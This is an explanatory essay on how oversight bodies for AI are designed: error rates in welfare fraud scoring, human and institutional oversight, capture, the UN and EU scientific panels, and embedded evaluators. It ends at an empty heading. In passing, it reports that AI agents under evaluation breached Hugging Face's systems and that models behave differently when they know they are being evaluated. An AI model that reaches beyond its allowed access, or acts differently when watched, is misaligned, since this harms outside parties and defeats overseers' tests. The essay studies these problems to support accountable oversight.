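# Designing oversight bodies for AI: expert review, elected boards and competence tests

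## What an AI oversight body does and how it can fail

An AI oversight body is a group of people outside the daily operation of an AI system, with a mandate to examine it and to advise on, correct or stop its use. The relevant systems are AI decision systems, whose outputs decide or strongly influence what happens to people. Courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, child protection agencies to choose which families to visit, and welfare offices to pick out claims that may be fraudulent. Governments hope these systems will make decisions more accurate and consistent, but critics say many of them make frequent errors, treat some groups worse than others and ignore individual circumstances.

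Whether an oversight body works depends largely on who sits on it. Members who do not understand the AI system will miss its faults, and members who owe something to the agency or the vendor may keep quiet about the faults they see.

### A city that scores welfare applications

A hypothetical case shows what the work involves. Suppose a city receives 10,000 welfare applications a year, of which 300 are fraudulent, and buys a system that scores each one for possible fraud. The system sends the 1,000 applications with the highest scores to investigators, who find fraud in 200 of them. The other 800 come from honest people, who wait longer for their money and have to let investigators examine their private lives. The system misses the remaining 100 fraudulent applications. The vendor can truthfully report that the system sorted 91 per cent of applications correctly, although a system that flagged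 nobody would reach 97 per cent.

An oversight body therefore needs more than the headline figure, starting with error rates by group. If the system flags 550 of 5,000 honest female applicants and 250 of 4,700 honest male applicants, the women face an 11 per cent risk of investigation and the men about 5 per cent. Missed frauds are harder to find, because the city discovers them only if it also investigates a random sample of the applications with low scores.

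The body also needs material that only the city or the vendor holds. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, asks for access to the source code, the training data and the history of the system's development, and wants agencies to track how often officials override the algorithm and for whom. Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, adds the system's purpose, the origin of its data and how well the data represent the people it scores. He points to public registers of government AI systems in Chile, Connecticut, Helsinki and Amsterdam as one way to disclose this information. Logs of individual scores and what officials did with them let the body reconstruct a disputed case. A record of changes is just as important, because a vendor who retrains the model or moves the threshold for investigation has in effect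 supplied a new system, and earlier test results no longer apply.

Amsterdam ran a real system of this kind, Smart Check. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, it gave each application a risk score based on municipal records of addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the city revised the model after tests revealed bias, then scrapped the system after a live pilot showed that some biases remained, including one against women. An oversight body that saw only the tests before launch could easily have approved the system.

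### From advice to veto

An oversight body can have six powers to act on its findings, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. With the power to advise, it can tell the welfare department that honest women face twice the risk that honest men do, but the department may ignore it. The power to publish lets the body share the same finding with the press, the city council and the applicants. If it can demand information, it doesn't have to rely on what the department chooses to hand over. The power to order changes lets it require, for instance, that the department remove a variable from the model by a fixed date. The power to suspend lets it stop the scoring until the department has repaired the system. A veto keeps the system out of use unless the body agrees.

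Many older institutions are towards the lower end of the scale. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, observes that ombudsmen and audit chambers can scrutinise agencies, expose waste and suggest improvements, but usually cannot enforce them, so parliament has to apply the pressure. He also notes that ombudsmen without formal sanctions can be very effective in securing redress, so a body's place on the scale does not determine how much influence it has. The steps also depend on one another. For example, a body that may publish but cannot demand the logs is limited to publishing what it can learn by other means.

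A body that can only suspend a system must first find the harm, whereas a veto power means the city must justify the system before it scores anyone. Green cites a working example in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The department writes a public report on the technology's proposed uses, impacts and governance, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal.

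### Why the official at the screen is not enough

Many laws rely on a cheaper safeguard, an official who sees the system's output and makes the final decision. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend some version of this. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen, most of them concerning American risk-assessment tools, stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which broadly means that the official can override the system, understands how it works and considers other information.

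Green found little evidence that people can do what human oversight policies expect of them. Officials often accept wrong advice and reject good advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of the algorithm's output, a popular remedy, sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong. Green attributes part of the problem to agencies adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to catch its mistakes.

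Green's second objection is that human oversight can shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent. Those who operated the system were disciplined, while those who chose it escaped blame. Green proposes replacing this arrangement with "institutional oversight", under which an agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with experimental evidence that its staff can work with it. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

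Later experiments have had mixed results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave AI recommendations to 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and found them just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), so the improvement came from the design of the software rather than from the person overseeing it.

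A trial in child protection had a more hopeful result. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which teams of social workers could consult a risk score when choosing which reported families to investigate. The teams consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions and kept full discretion. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21 per cent relative to the control group, with no rise in the overall number of investigations. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to model that comparison because the agency could not lawfully let the algorithm decide. Unlike many officials, the workers had information that the algorithm lacked and discussed their decisions in groups of about five.

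Research on courts is also mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges often override the algorithm and that some judges outperform it. Accounts of a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Chen conflict. *Man and machine* says algorithmic advice made participants more accurate, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says it did not. Both report that the effects differed by race.

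Green's general verdict on human overseers now looks too sweeping, but his case for an outside institution still holds, and the child protection trial supports it. Researchers needed random assignment and statewide hospital records to establish that the teams were doing well, which no team could have learned from its own meetings. The welfare official is in the same position. She sees only flagged files, four in five of them from honest people, so she cannot see the 100 missed frauds or the rates for men and women across the city. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI assurance in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

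### Shaping a decision and correcting it

Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, calls the two positions first-degree and second-degree oversight. A first-degree overseer can change the outcome before it takes effect, like a doctor weighing a diagnostic suggestion or a welfare official deciding whether to open an investigation. A second-degree overseer corrects outcomes afterwards, through reviews, audits, appeals or checks of the system's logs. Laux's example of second-degree oversight added to first-degree oversight is Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the removal of posts, where content moderators are the first-degree overseers. Most of the powers on the scale above belong to second-degree overseers. A veto before launch fits the scheme less neatly, because it corrects no individual decision but determines whether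 the system will make any.

According to Laux, overseers of both degrees can fail because they lack competence or face the wrong incentives. The competence they need depends on their role. A doctor who uses a medical AI must know medicine, while the auditor of that AI may need advanced statistics more than a medical education. Incentives are wrong when overseers have too little time to form their own view, grow bored, or stand to gain from a lenient finding. Green again raised the problem of time in a comment quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), saying that overseers work to a tight schedule and have many cases to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that an override not harm the career of an official whose employer counts completed cases.

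The law deals more readily with competence than with incentives. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act mandates human oversight of high-risk systems and requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. This awareness does not address incentives such as an auditor's fear of losing a client.

Laux's own answer is to build distrust of the overseers into the institution, as democracies do when they limit terms of office or put twelve people on a jury. He derives six principles from democratic theory:

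- Justification: overseers must show that they have a right to their authority and the skill to use it, preferably through tests of how well they perform.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that none comes to depend on a single developer.
- Collective decisions: several people judge together, which makes it harder for one corrupt or biased member to settle the result.
- Limited competence of institutions, where "competence" means legal remit: no overseer holds all the power, and others of similar technical skill can check it.
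- Justiciability and accountability: people whom a decision harms can appeal, complain or sue.
- Transparency: the public can learn how the oversight works, how well it performs and whether a human is really involved.

Laux applied these arguments from political theory to a draft of the AI Act, and he acknowledges where they conflict. Rotating auditors protects impartiality, but they need time to learn how to examine an AI system, and rotation loses some of that experience. He suggests some rotation together with a minimum threshold of competence. Groups can also polarise or amplify their members' errors, and a pair of reviewers is almost always too small to gain much from pooling judgements.

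### Capture, independence, accountability and legitimacy

Capture is the gradual shift of an oversight body towards the interests of those it oversees, or of another organised group. It can happen without a bribe or even a conscious choice, and it has several causes. Money is the most obvious, and Laux warns that auditors may go easy on a large developer to win the next commission. Members may also be swayed more slowly if they expect their future jobs to come from the industry or agency they examine. Even members with no financial tie can be influenced if they depend on the overseen party for information. For example, a welfare department that chooses which files they see can shape their findings.

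A shared outlook is the hardest of the four to detect. Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes expert circles in which common methods, standards of evidence and job prospects settle disagreements before outsiders hear of them. Statisticians on the city's oversight body might argue for months over how best to measure fairness between men and women and never ask whether the city should score welfare applicants at all. He concedes that involving citizens may not prevent this, since experts can also capture a deliberative body if it hears no competing experts.

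The usual defence is independence, which means that members can reach and publish a finding without losing their post, pay or access for it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants an authority separate from the executive to supervise the state's use of AI for this reason. But if nobody can remove the members, they may be idle, wrong or captured by someone else without anyone being able to act.

That is why a body also needs accountability, which Bovens defines more strictly than everyday use does, as a relationship between an actor and a forum such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor, and the forum can pass a judgement that may lead to consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, but if none are possible, the actor is only supplying information. By this definition, a city that posts its error rates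 online is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the figures. Consulting applicants beforehand doesn't count either, because accountability concerns what someone has already done. The welfare department must answer to the oversight body, which must itself answer to someone else.

Legitimacy is a body's standing to have its decisions accepted by people who disagree with them. Laux divides it into a right to rule and the competence to do the job, and a body can have one without the other. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that in Amsterdam, a supporter of Smart Check, de Koning, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while a critic, de Zwart, saw a risk to recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove. Better statistics would not have settled this disagreement, and procedural safeguards may not either.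 The Max Planck Society reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic rejection of it.

### Three answers to the question of membership

International expert review relies on independent scientists who have the knowledge to assess evidence across borders. Voters choose the citizens on an elected board for that office alone, which gives the members the right to decide, for example, whether catching 200 frauds justifies investigating 800 honest people. A competence requirement determines who is fit to serve by admitting only candidates who have shown that they can follow scientific evidence. Its strictest form is a scientific literacy test.

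## International scientific panels

A scientific panel is a group of appointed experts who assess evidence and report it to decision-makers. An international panel draws its members from many countries and reports to all their governments. It would collect published studies of systems such as those that score welfare claims for fraud, and tell governments how often they err, for whom, and how confident researchers are in the figures. A welfare department could then compare its vendor's promises with results elsewhere. An auditor, rather than the panel, would inspect the files of a particular city's system.

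The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations set up to advise governments, reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable AI models. But even correct findings change nothing if governments ignore them. Panel designers often assume that governments are more likely to use findings they helped produce. However, those governments can also soften the findings, and panels differ mainly in how they deal with this.

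### The climate panel's procedure

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for 195 member governments and does no research of its own. The governments first meet in a plenary to agree the outline of the next report, which settles the questions it will answer. Governments and scientific organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues explain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that individuals disclose their interests privately and a standing committee reviews them for conflicts in confidence.

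The authors then write the chapters. Outside experts comment on a first draft, experts and governments comment on a second, and the authors must address every comment. For the IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors addressed more than 78,000 comments.

The last step is approval. Government delegates and authors go line by line through the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials will read, until no government objects to any sentence. The authors are there to resist wording that the chapters do not support. Scientists keep control of the chapters, because governments accept them as a whole and do not edit them.

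Suppose a panel on AI worked this way, and its chapter on welfare found that fraud-scoring systems send investigators to honest women about twice as often as to honest men. The draft summary includes this finding. A delegation whose government has just bought such a system wants the summary to say instead that error rates may differ between groups in some settings. Other delegations object, and after some hours they all agree to say that several systems have shown higher error rates for women. The figure remains in the chapter, so researchers can still find it, though most ministers will not see it.

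This procedure protects the underlying evidence from government interference and makes it hard for a minister to dismiss a summary that her own delegation accepted. But it also weakens the wording and takes a great deal of time, since one determined delegation can hold up all the others. Tucker and colleagues consider the government-approved summary a greater threat to the IPCC's independence than the panel's funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes approval as increasingly difficult now that climate change is so politicised. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

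Oweke puts a full IPCC cycle at six to seven years. This allows for extensive review and is workable for climate science. But a panel that took up the AI welfare systems of 2020 on this schedule would report in 2026 or 2027, when vendors would probably have retrained or replaced most of them.

### Choosing forty members for the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its AI panel by consensus in August 2025. Each year the panel must summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It can also issue shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. Its powers are near the bottom of the scale from advice to veto. It can advise and publish but cannot set or enforce rules, and its mandate gives it no power to make a company or agency open its files.

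Anyone could apply to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through an open call. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for each of the 40 places. Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026) names three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, balanced by region, sex and discipline, with "due consideration" for government nominees. Nineteen of the 40 are women, and no country has more than two members.

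On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the whole list for three years, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The UN's record of the meeting shows that the United States asked for the vote and opposed the list together with Paraguay. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" new technology. Part of this objection does not apply, since the panel cannot regulate anything. The opposition still matters because the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to recent estimates cited in the panel's report. One of the governments best placed to act on the panel's findings has therefore rejected it, although two Americans serve on it.

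Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member. Its representative said the expert nominated by Russia kept close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose one without withholding support from the other 39. Such a vote can give a panel legitimacy, but it is a poor way to examine individual members.

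Members' ties to industry raise a similar problem. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two such members: Joëlle Barral, a French senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian principal research scientist at Microsoft. The limit of two members per country applies to nationality, so it doesn't restrict how many members work for American companies. A geographically balanced panel can therefore still have several members who depend on the same small industry for their salaries.

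People inside the companies know things that outsiders don't, and a panel without them might misjudge what the systems can do. But Oweke points out that some of these companies have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. A panel member employed by one of them has a reason to be careful, even if nobody has told them to be.

### Writing the rules while writing the report

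At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of member governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting, approval and decision-making. The UN's AI panel has no plenary. Oweke reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution that did not set out how it would get its rules. That left the panel's members to write them. At their first meeting, Guterres told them that within a few months they would establish their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The United Kingdom had already urged them to publish their procedures, including how they would handle differences of opinion.

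The panel's members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa to lead them. The two described the panel's methods at a General Assembly session on 19 June, before the panel had published anything. The UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026) is an automatic transcript of that session. The panel divided its subject among seven working groups, on topics ranging from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, and members ranked the groups they wanted to join. A volunteer kept each group on schedule but had no extra say over the text. Every member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings.

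The members met in person for three days in Madrid in April and held more than 60 meetings online over the course of the work. After Madrid, an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group met weekly to make urgent decisions. Most members attended two or three meetings a week on top of their ordinary jobs. They finished in time for publication on 1 July, about four months after their first meeting.

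In Madrid the members also asked what would happen if one of them disagreed strongly enough with a conclusion to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and choose whether to sign it, and that the report would record any disagreement at the end, so no one could veto the majority's view. According to Bengio, no member used the option, because they had resolved their differences through negotiation.

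Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 people have to agree, they move towards the centre, and that the report should be taken as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said that scientists from rival countries had agreed remarkably easily on most questions. If she is right, the problems with line-by-line approval come mostly from governments and much less from national differences among scientists. But she was describing her own panel's success to the people who had appointed it, and an outsider would want to check her account against the drafts.

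A sign-off at the end seems a poor way to record doubt. A member who accepts nearly everything but thinks one figure rests on weak studies must either formally disagree or let the figure pass. The report itself uses a looser formula, a "broad consensus" in which members do not necessarily endorse every point. Readers can tell from this that some members had reservations, but not about which findings.

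The largest gap was in outside review. The panel presented the July text as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, and in June Bengio still spoke of "potentially" setting up a way to consult them. IPCC authors would have received thousands of comments by that stage. The panel was honest in labelling its report preliminary, and according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report is due for a second global meeting on AI governance in May 2027. The July text nevertheless went straight to the inaugural meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where it served as the common scientific starting point.

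The panel's shorter briefs come out even faster. It issued the first on 21 September 2026, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the panel released an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders gathering in New York would have it. Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. They are probably still worth having, because a thoroughly reviewed account published years after the incident would be of little use to governments. But governments should give a brief like this less weight than a reviewed report, which is harder to remember when both carry the UN's name.

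### Independence that outsiders cannot check

At the June session the European Union asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest, since many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It also wanted assurance that those organisations had no access to the panel's deliberations. Ressa answered that members disclose their interests continually, that confidentiality arrangements apply, and that the panel strictly limits who can see its documents or attend its meetings. Members raise concerns about undue influence openly among themselves. Each has also formally promised, as a UN "expert on mission", not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

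These are reasonable safeguards, but they work inside the panel, where the public cannot see them. Tucker and colleagues, writing a week after the report appeared, found no declarations of individual members' interests in it. The report names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave, in what form or on what conditions. The critics stress that none of this is evidence of capture, but they object that readers have to take the panel's independence on trust. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so they are unlikely to be motivated by hostility to the idea.

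Some other scientific bodies disclose more about their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC's confidential system is the most private of those that Tucker and colleagues compare, though a standing committee reviews what members disclose. Tucker and colleagues favour itemised public declarations for the UN panel, with its own committee to review them and rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

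Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. A newspaper allegation proves little by itself, but a panel that had published its members' declarations of interest and its donors' conditions could point to them in response, and readers could judge for themselves.

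Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel relies heavily on evidence from AI developers, or from organisations close to them, for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Declarations of interest would not solve this problem, because depending on the overseen party for information can capture even members with no financial tie to it. A panel that only summarises existing research can hardly avoid this dependence, since outsiders have published little about the newest systems. It can, however, mark which figures come from the companies and explain how far it trusts them.

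They are also concerned that the report gives more space to the most advanced AI and possible catastrophes than to the harms of systems already in use, and they believe this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but unless the panel explains how it ranked its topics, readers cannot tell whether a subject is prominent because the evidence is alarming or because people who study it were on the panel. How the panel chose its subjects matters more to someone wrongly flagged by a welfare system than whether a member owns shares.

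Oweke recalls that governments wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical help. They did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies, and may give "substantive" support when the panel asks for it. It also helped review the candidates for the panel. The panel has taken some precautions. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. Tucker and colleagues want the scientific work to be more clearly separated from an office that has its own policies.

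### One chair for the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has a simpler structure. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, the government commissioned Bengio to chair the report after an AI summit in November 2023. An interim version followed in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Participating governments and international organisations nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members advise the chair but do not approve the text. The chair and the writers have full discretion over the content, so they can consider a government's comments without having to adopt them.

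This gives governments a regular way to point out mistakes without letting them negotiate the wording, but it also gives one person a lot of responsibility. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the principles and procedures three months before the interim version appeared. They require an open and publicly known process, subject to government confidentiality and security classification. The UN panel, which has a broader mandate, took these steps in the opposite order.

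The safety report is also narrower. It covers the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, while the UN panel must cover education, farming, jobs and culture as well. If both reach the same conclusion, governments should not treat one as independent confirmation of the other. Both draw on much the same literature, and Bengio, who heads one and co-chairs the other, has had a leading role in interpreting it each time.

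### The EU panel and the qualified alert

The European Union has attached its scientific panel to a regulator. The European Commission (2025) limited the panel to 60 experts and used an open call to find them. Candidates may include a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise. Under the call, the experts help develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and advise on which of these models pose a systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). On request, they also assist market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police AI products.

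The EU panel has stricter independence rules than the UN panel. The European Commission (2025) wants the experts to be independent from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so an employee of Google DeepMind or Microsoft who could sit on the UN panel should not sit on this one. The AI Act also forbids the experts to take instructions and requires each of them to publicly declare their interests. These rules cover much of what Tucker and colleagues ask of the UN.

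The panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert". Under the AI Act, the experts can send the Commission's AI Office a reasoned warning that a particular general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The Commission may then require documents from the provider, evaluate the model and ask the provider to reduce the risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or take it off the market. The alert does not oblige the Commission to do any of this, and the experts cannot suspend anything themselves.

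Even so, an alert is considerably stronger than a published report. It goes to a named office with legal powers and concerns a named model, and the office would find it awkward to explain later why it had ignored a reasoned warning from its own scientists. The experts can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider on their behalf, whereas the UN panel has to rely on what companies and outside researchers choose to publish.

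The experts share control of their procedure with the secretariat. According to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), they adopt their rules by a simple majority, but only if the secretariat has proposed the rules and agrees to them, and the two review the rules together at least every two years. A majority of scientists who wanted a quicker or more public way of raising the alarm would therefore need the secretariat's consent. The rules must also provide for voting by silence, in which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This can save days in an emergency, but it counts members who haven't read the text as agreeing to it.

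The alerts are also limited to general-purpose models, so the EU's experts could not have raised one about Smart Check, the system Amsterdam trained to score welfare applications. They could have helped a national authority that was already investigating it, but only if the authority had asked.

### How close governments should come

Before the General Assembly had settled the UN panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) argued in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that governments should be part of the panel. Their Oxford white paper proposed a council of 40 states, which the Assembly would elect for three-year terms. Each region would have three or four reserved seats, and the rest would be open. By custom, the leading AI countries would always have a seat, because leaving them out would damage the panel's credibility.

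Scientists would still write the reports. The UN would shortlist 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government, and the council would approve the list. Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 further specialists, would supply the material, and up to three people in each group could have ties to industry. Separate councils for companies and for civil society would comment on the drafts. The panel could therefore hear from people inside the companies without putting them on the committee that writes the final text. The actual UN panel has a smaller share of industry employees than these working groups might have, but those employees take part in every decision.

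The finished report would then go to the 40 states, and any of them could add a footnote saying it disagreed. To change the experts' wording, a state would need the votes of two-thirds of the council, or 27 votes if all 40 take part.

At the IPCC, by contrast, a government that dislikes a sentence can keep objecting until the others agree to something milder, and readers of the final summary cannot see who asked for the change. Under the Oxford rule, a government defending a fraud-scoring system could reject the finding about honest women only in a footnote under its own name, and the finding would stay in the text. It could weaken the sentence only if 26 other governments joined it.

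One weakness of the rule is that the council would also have to approve the whole report by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states voting together could refuse it. Morse and colleagues limit the effect of a refusal by letting the working groups publish their own reports without the council's approval. The states could not keep the evidence secret, but they could still deny it the official endorsement that the council exists to provide.

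Morse and colleagues expect government support to increase a report's publicity and its effect on policy. They support this mainly with comparisons to civil aviation and nuclear energy, where councils of states supervise technical work. Those councils set or approve standards, and governments have practical reasons to want aircraft and reactors to follow common rules. They have no such reason to act on a summary of AI research. The white paper does not measure whether government approval makes scientific reports more influential, so the benefit is plausible but unproven, while the drawbacks of delay and compromises over wording are easier to see.

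The Assembly took the opposite approach. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel, and more say over nominations. Richer countries firmly opposed any such channel. Bengio has since defended a related restriction, that the panel makes no policy recommendations, arguing that these would quickly politicise it. Oweke is less sure that keeping the panel at a distance from governments is safe. He thinks a panel too close to governments loses its scientific credibility, while one cut off from them may produce work that no policymaker can use.

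The first year offers some evidence for both sides. Giving governments no say over the text did not win over the United States, which objected to the UN's role rather than to biased science. But a council seat might not have won it over either, and a hostile government could have done more damage with a seat than without one. The panel also delivered a report in four months, and 40 governments might not have agreed on it in that time, even under a two-thirds rule.

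Governments have kept a lot of influence over the panel. They appointed its members, pay much of the cost and set the report's deadline. They also press their priorities in public. At the June session, India asked the panel to give equal attention to the opportunities AI offers developing countries, and the EU suggested nine subjects for briefs. Ressa replied that the panel had already discussed briefs on two of them, the environment and children. The panel itself chose the subject of its first brief, the breach at Hugging Face.

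Pressure over which subjects a panel studies seems easier to tolerate than pressure over its findings. If a government asks whether fraud scoring saves money, the scientists can still answer that it doesn't. But some important questions may never be asked, since governments that run such systems may be slow to request a study of the honest people they investigate. A panel can guard against this by taking suggestions from governments in public, making the final choice itself and explaining what it left out. The Oxford footnote would fit this arrangement, provided it did not come with the power to refuse the whole report. None of this would tell a government how many wrongful investigations are acceptable for each fraud it catches, because that is a question of values that scientists have no special right to settle.

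## Auditors and evaluators who inspect a particular system

An auditor is an outside person or firm that inspects a particular system or company against stated criteria. An auditor of the city's fraud-scoring system needs material that only the city or its vendor holds, whereas a scientific panel can work mostly from published studies. The companies that build the most capable AI models also work with evaluators, who test what a model can do and how it behaves, often before anyone has agreed on criteria.

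Until recently, these evaluators usually saw a model only when it was finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that tests at that stage could not have caught failures like the breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the finished model.

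In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded evaluators", who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. The first agreements show how a company can influence every step of an inspection.

### From scope to publication

An inspection's scope limits what it can find. If the city asks an auditor only whether its system sorts applications correctly, the auditor will report the vendor's 91 per cent and miss the higher risk to honest women. At OpenAI, the nonprofit evaluator METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR sets its own priorities within that run but has no agreed right to move to another. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR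 had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. The magazine has an interest of its own, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's access terms are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

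Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that outside assessors need employees to tell them what they have missed, and that they cannot read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both views. OpenAI's reply does not help employees who want to raise a concern without the company knowing.

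An inspector who chooses her own methods still depends on the company for complete records, computing power and time. The inspected party can also prepare. For example, a welfare department that knows which month's files the auditor will sample can take unusual care that month. AI models can create a similar problem without their developer's help, since earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour.

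The company then sees a draft. This is reasonable, because the company may notice that the auditor has misread a column of data, but it also gives the company a chance to remove material. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

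Anthropic is developing three tiers of publication rights for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier have more access and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact confidential details from their work, but they may publicly challenge the redactions. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Any evaluator hoping to move up a tier has a reason not to annoy the company that makes the decision, though nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its review.

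### Six days at OpenAI

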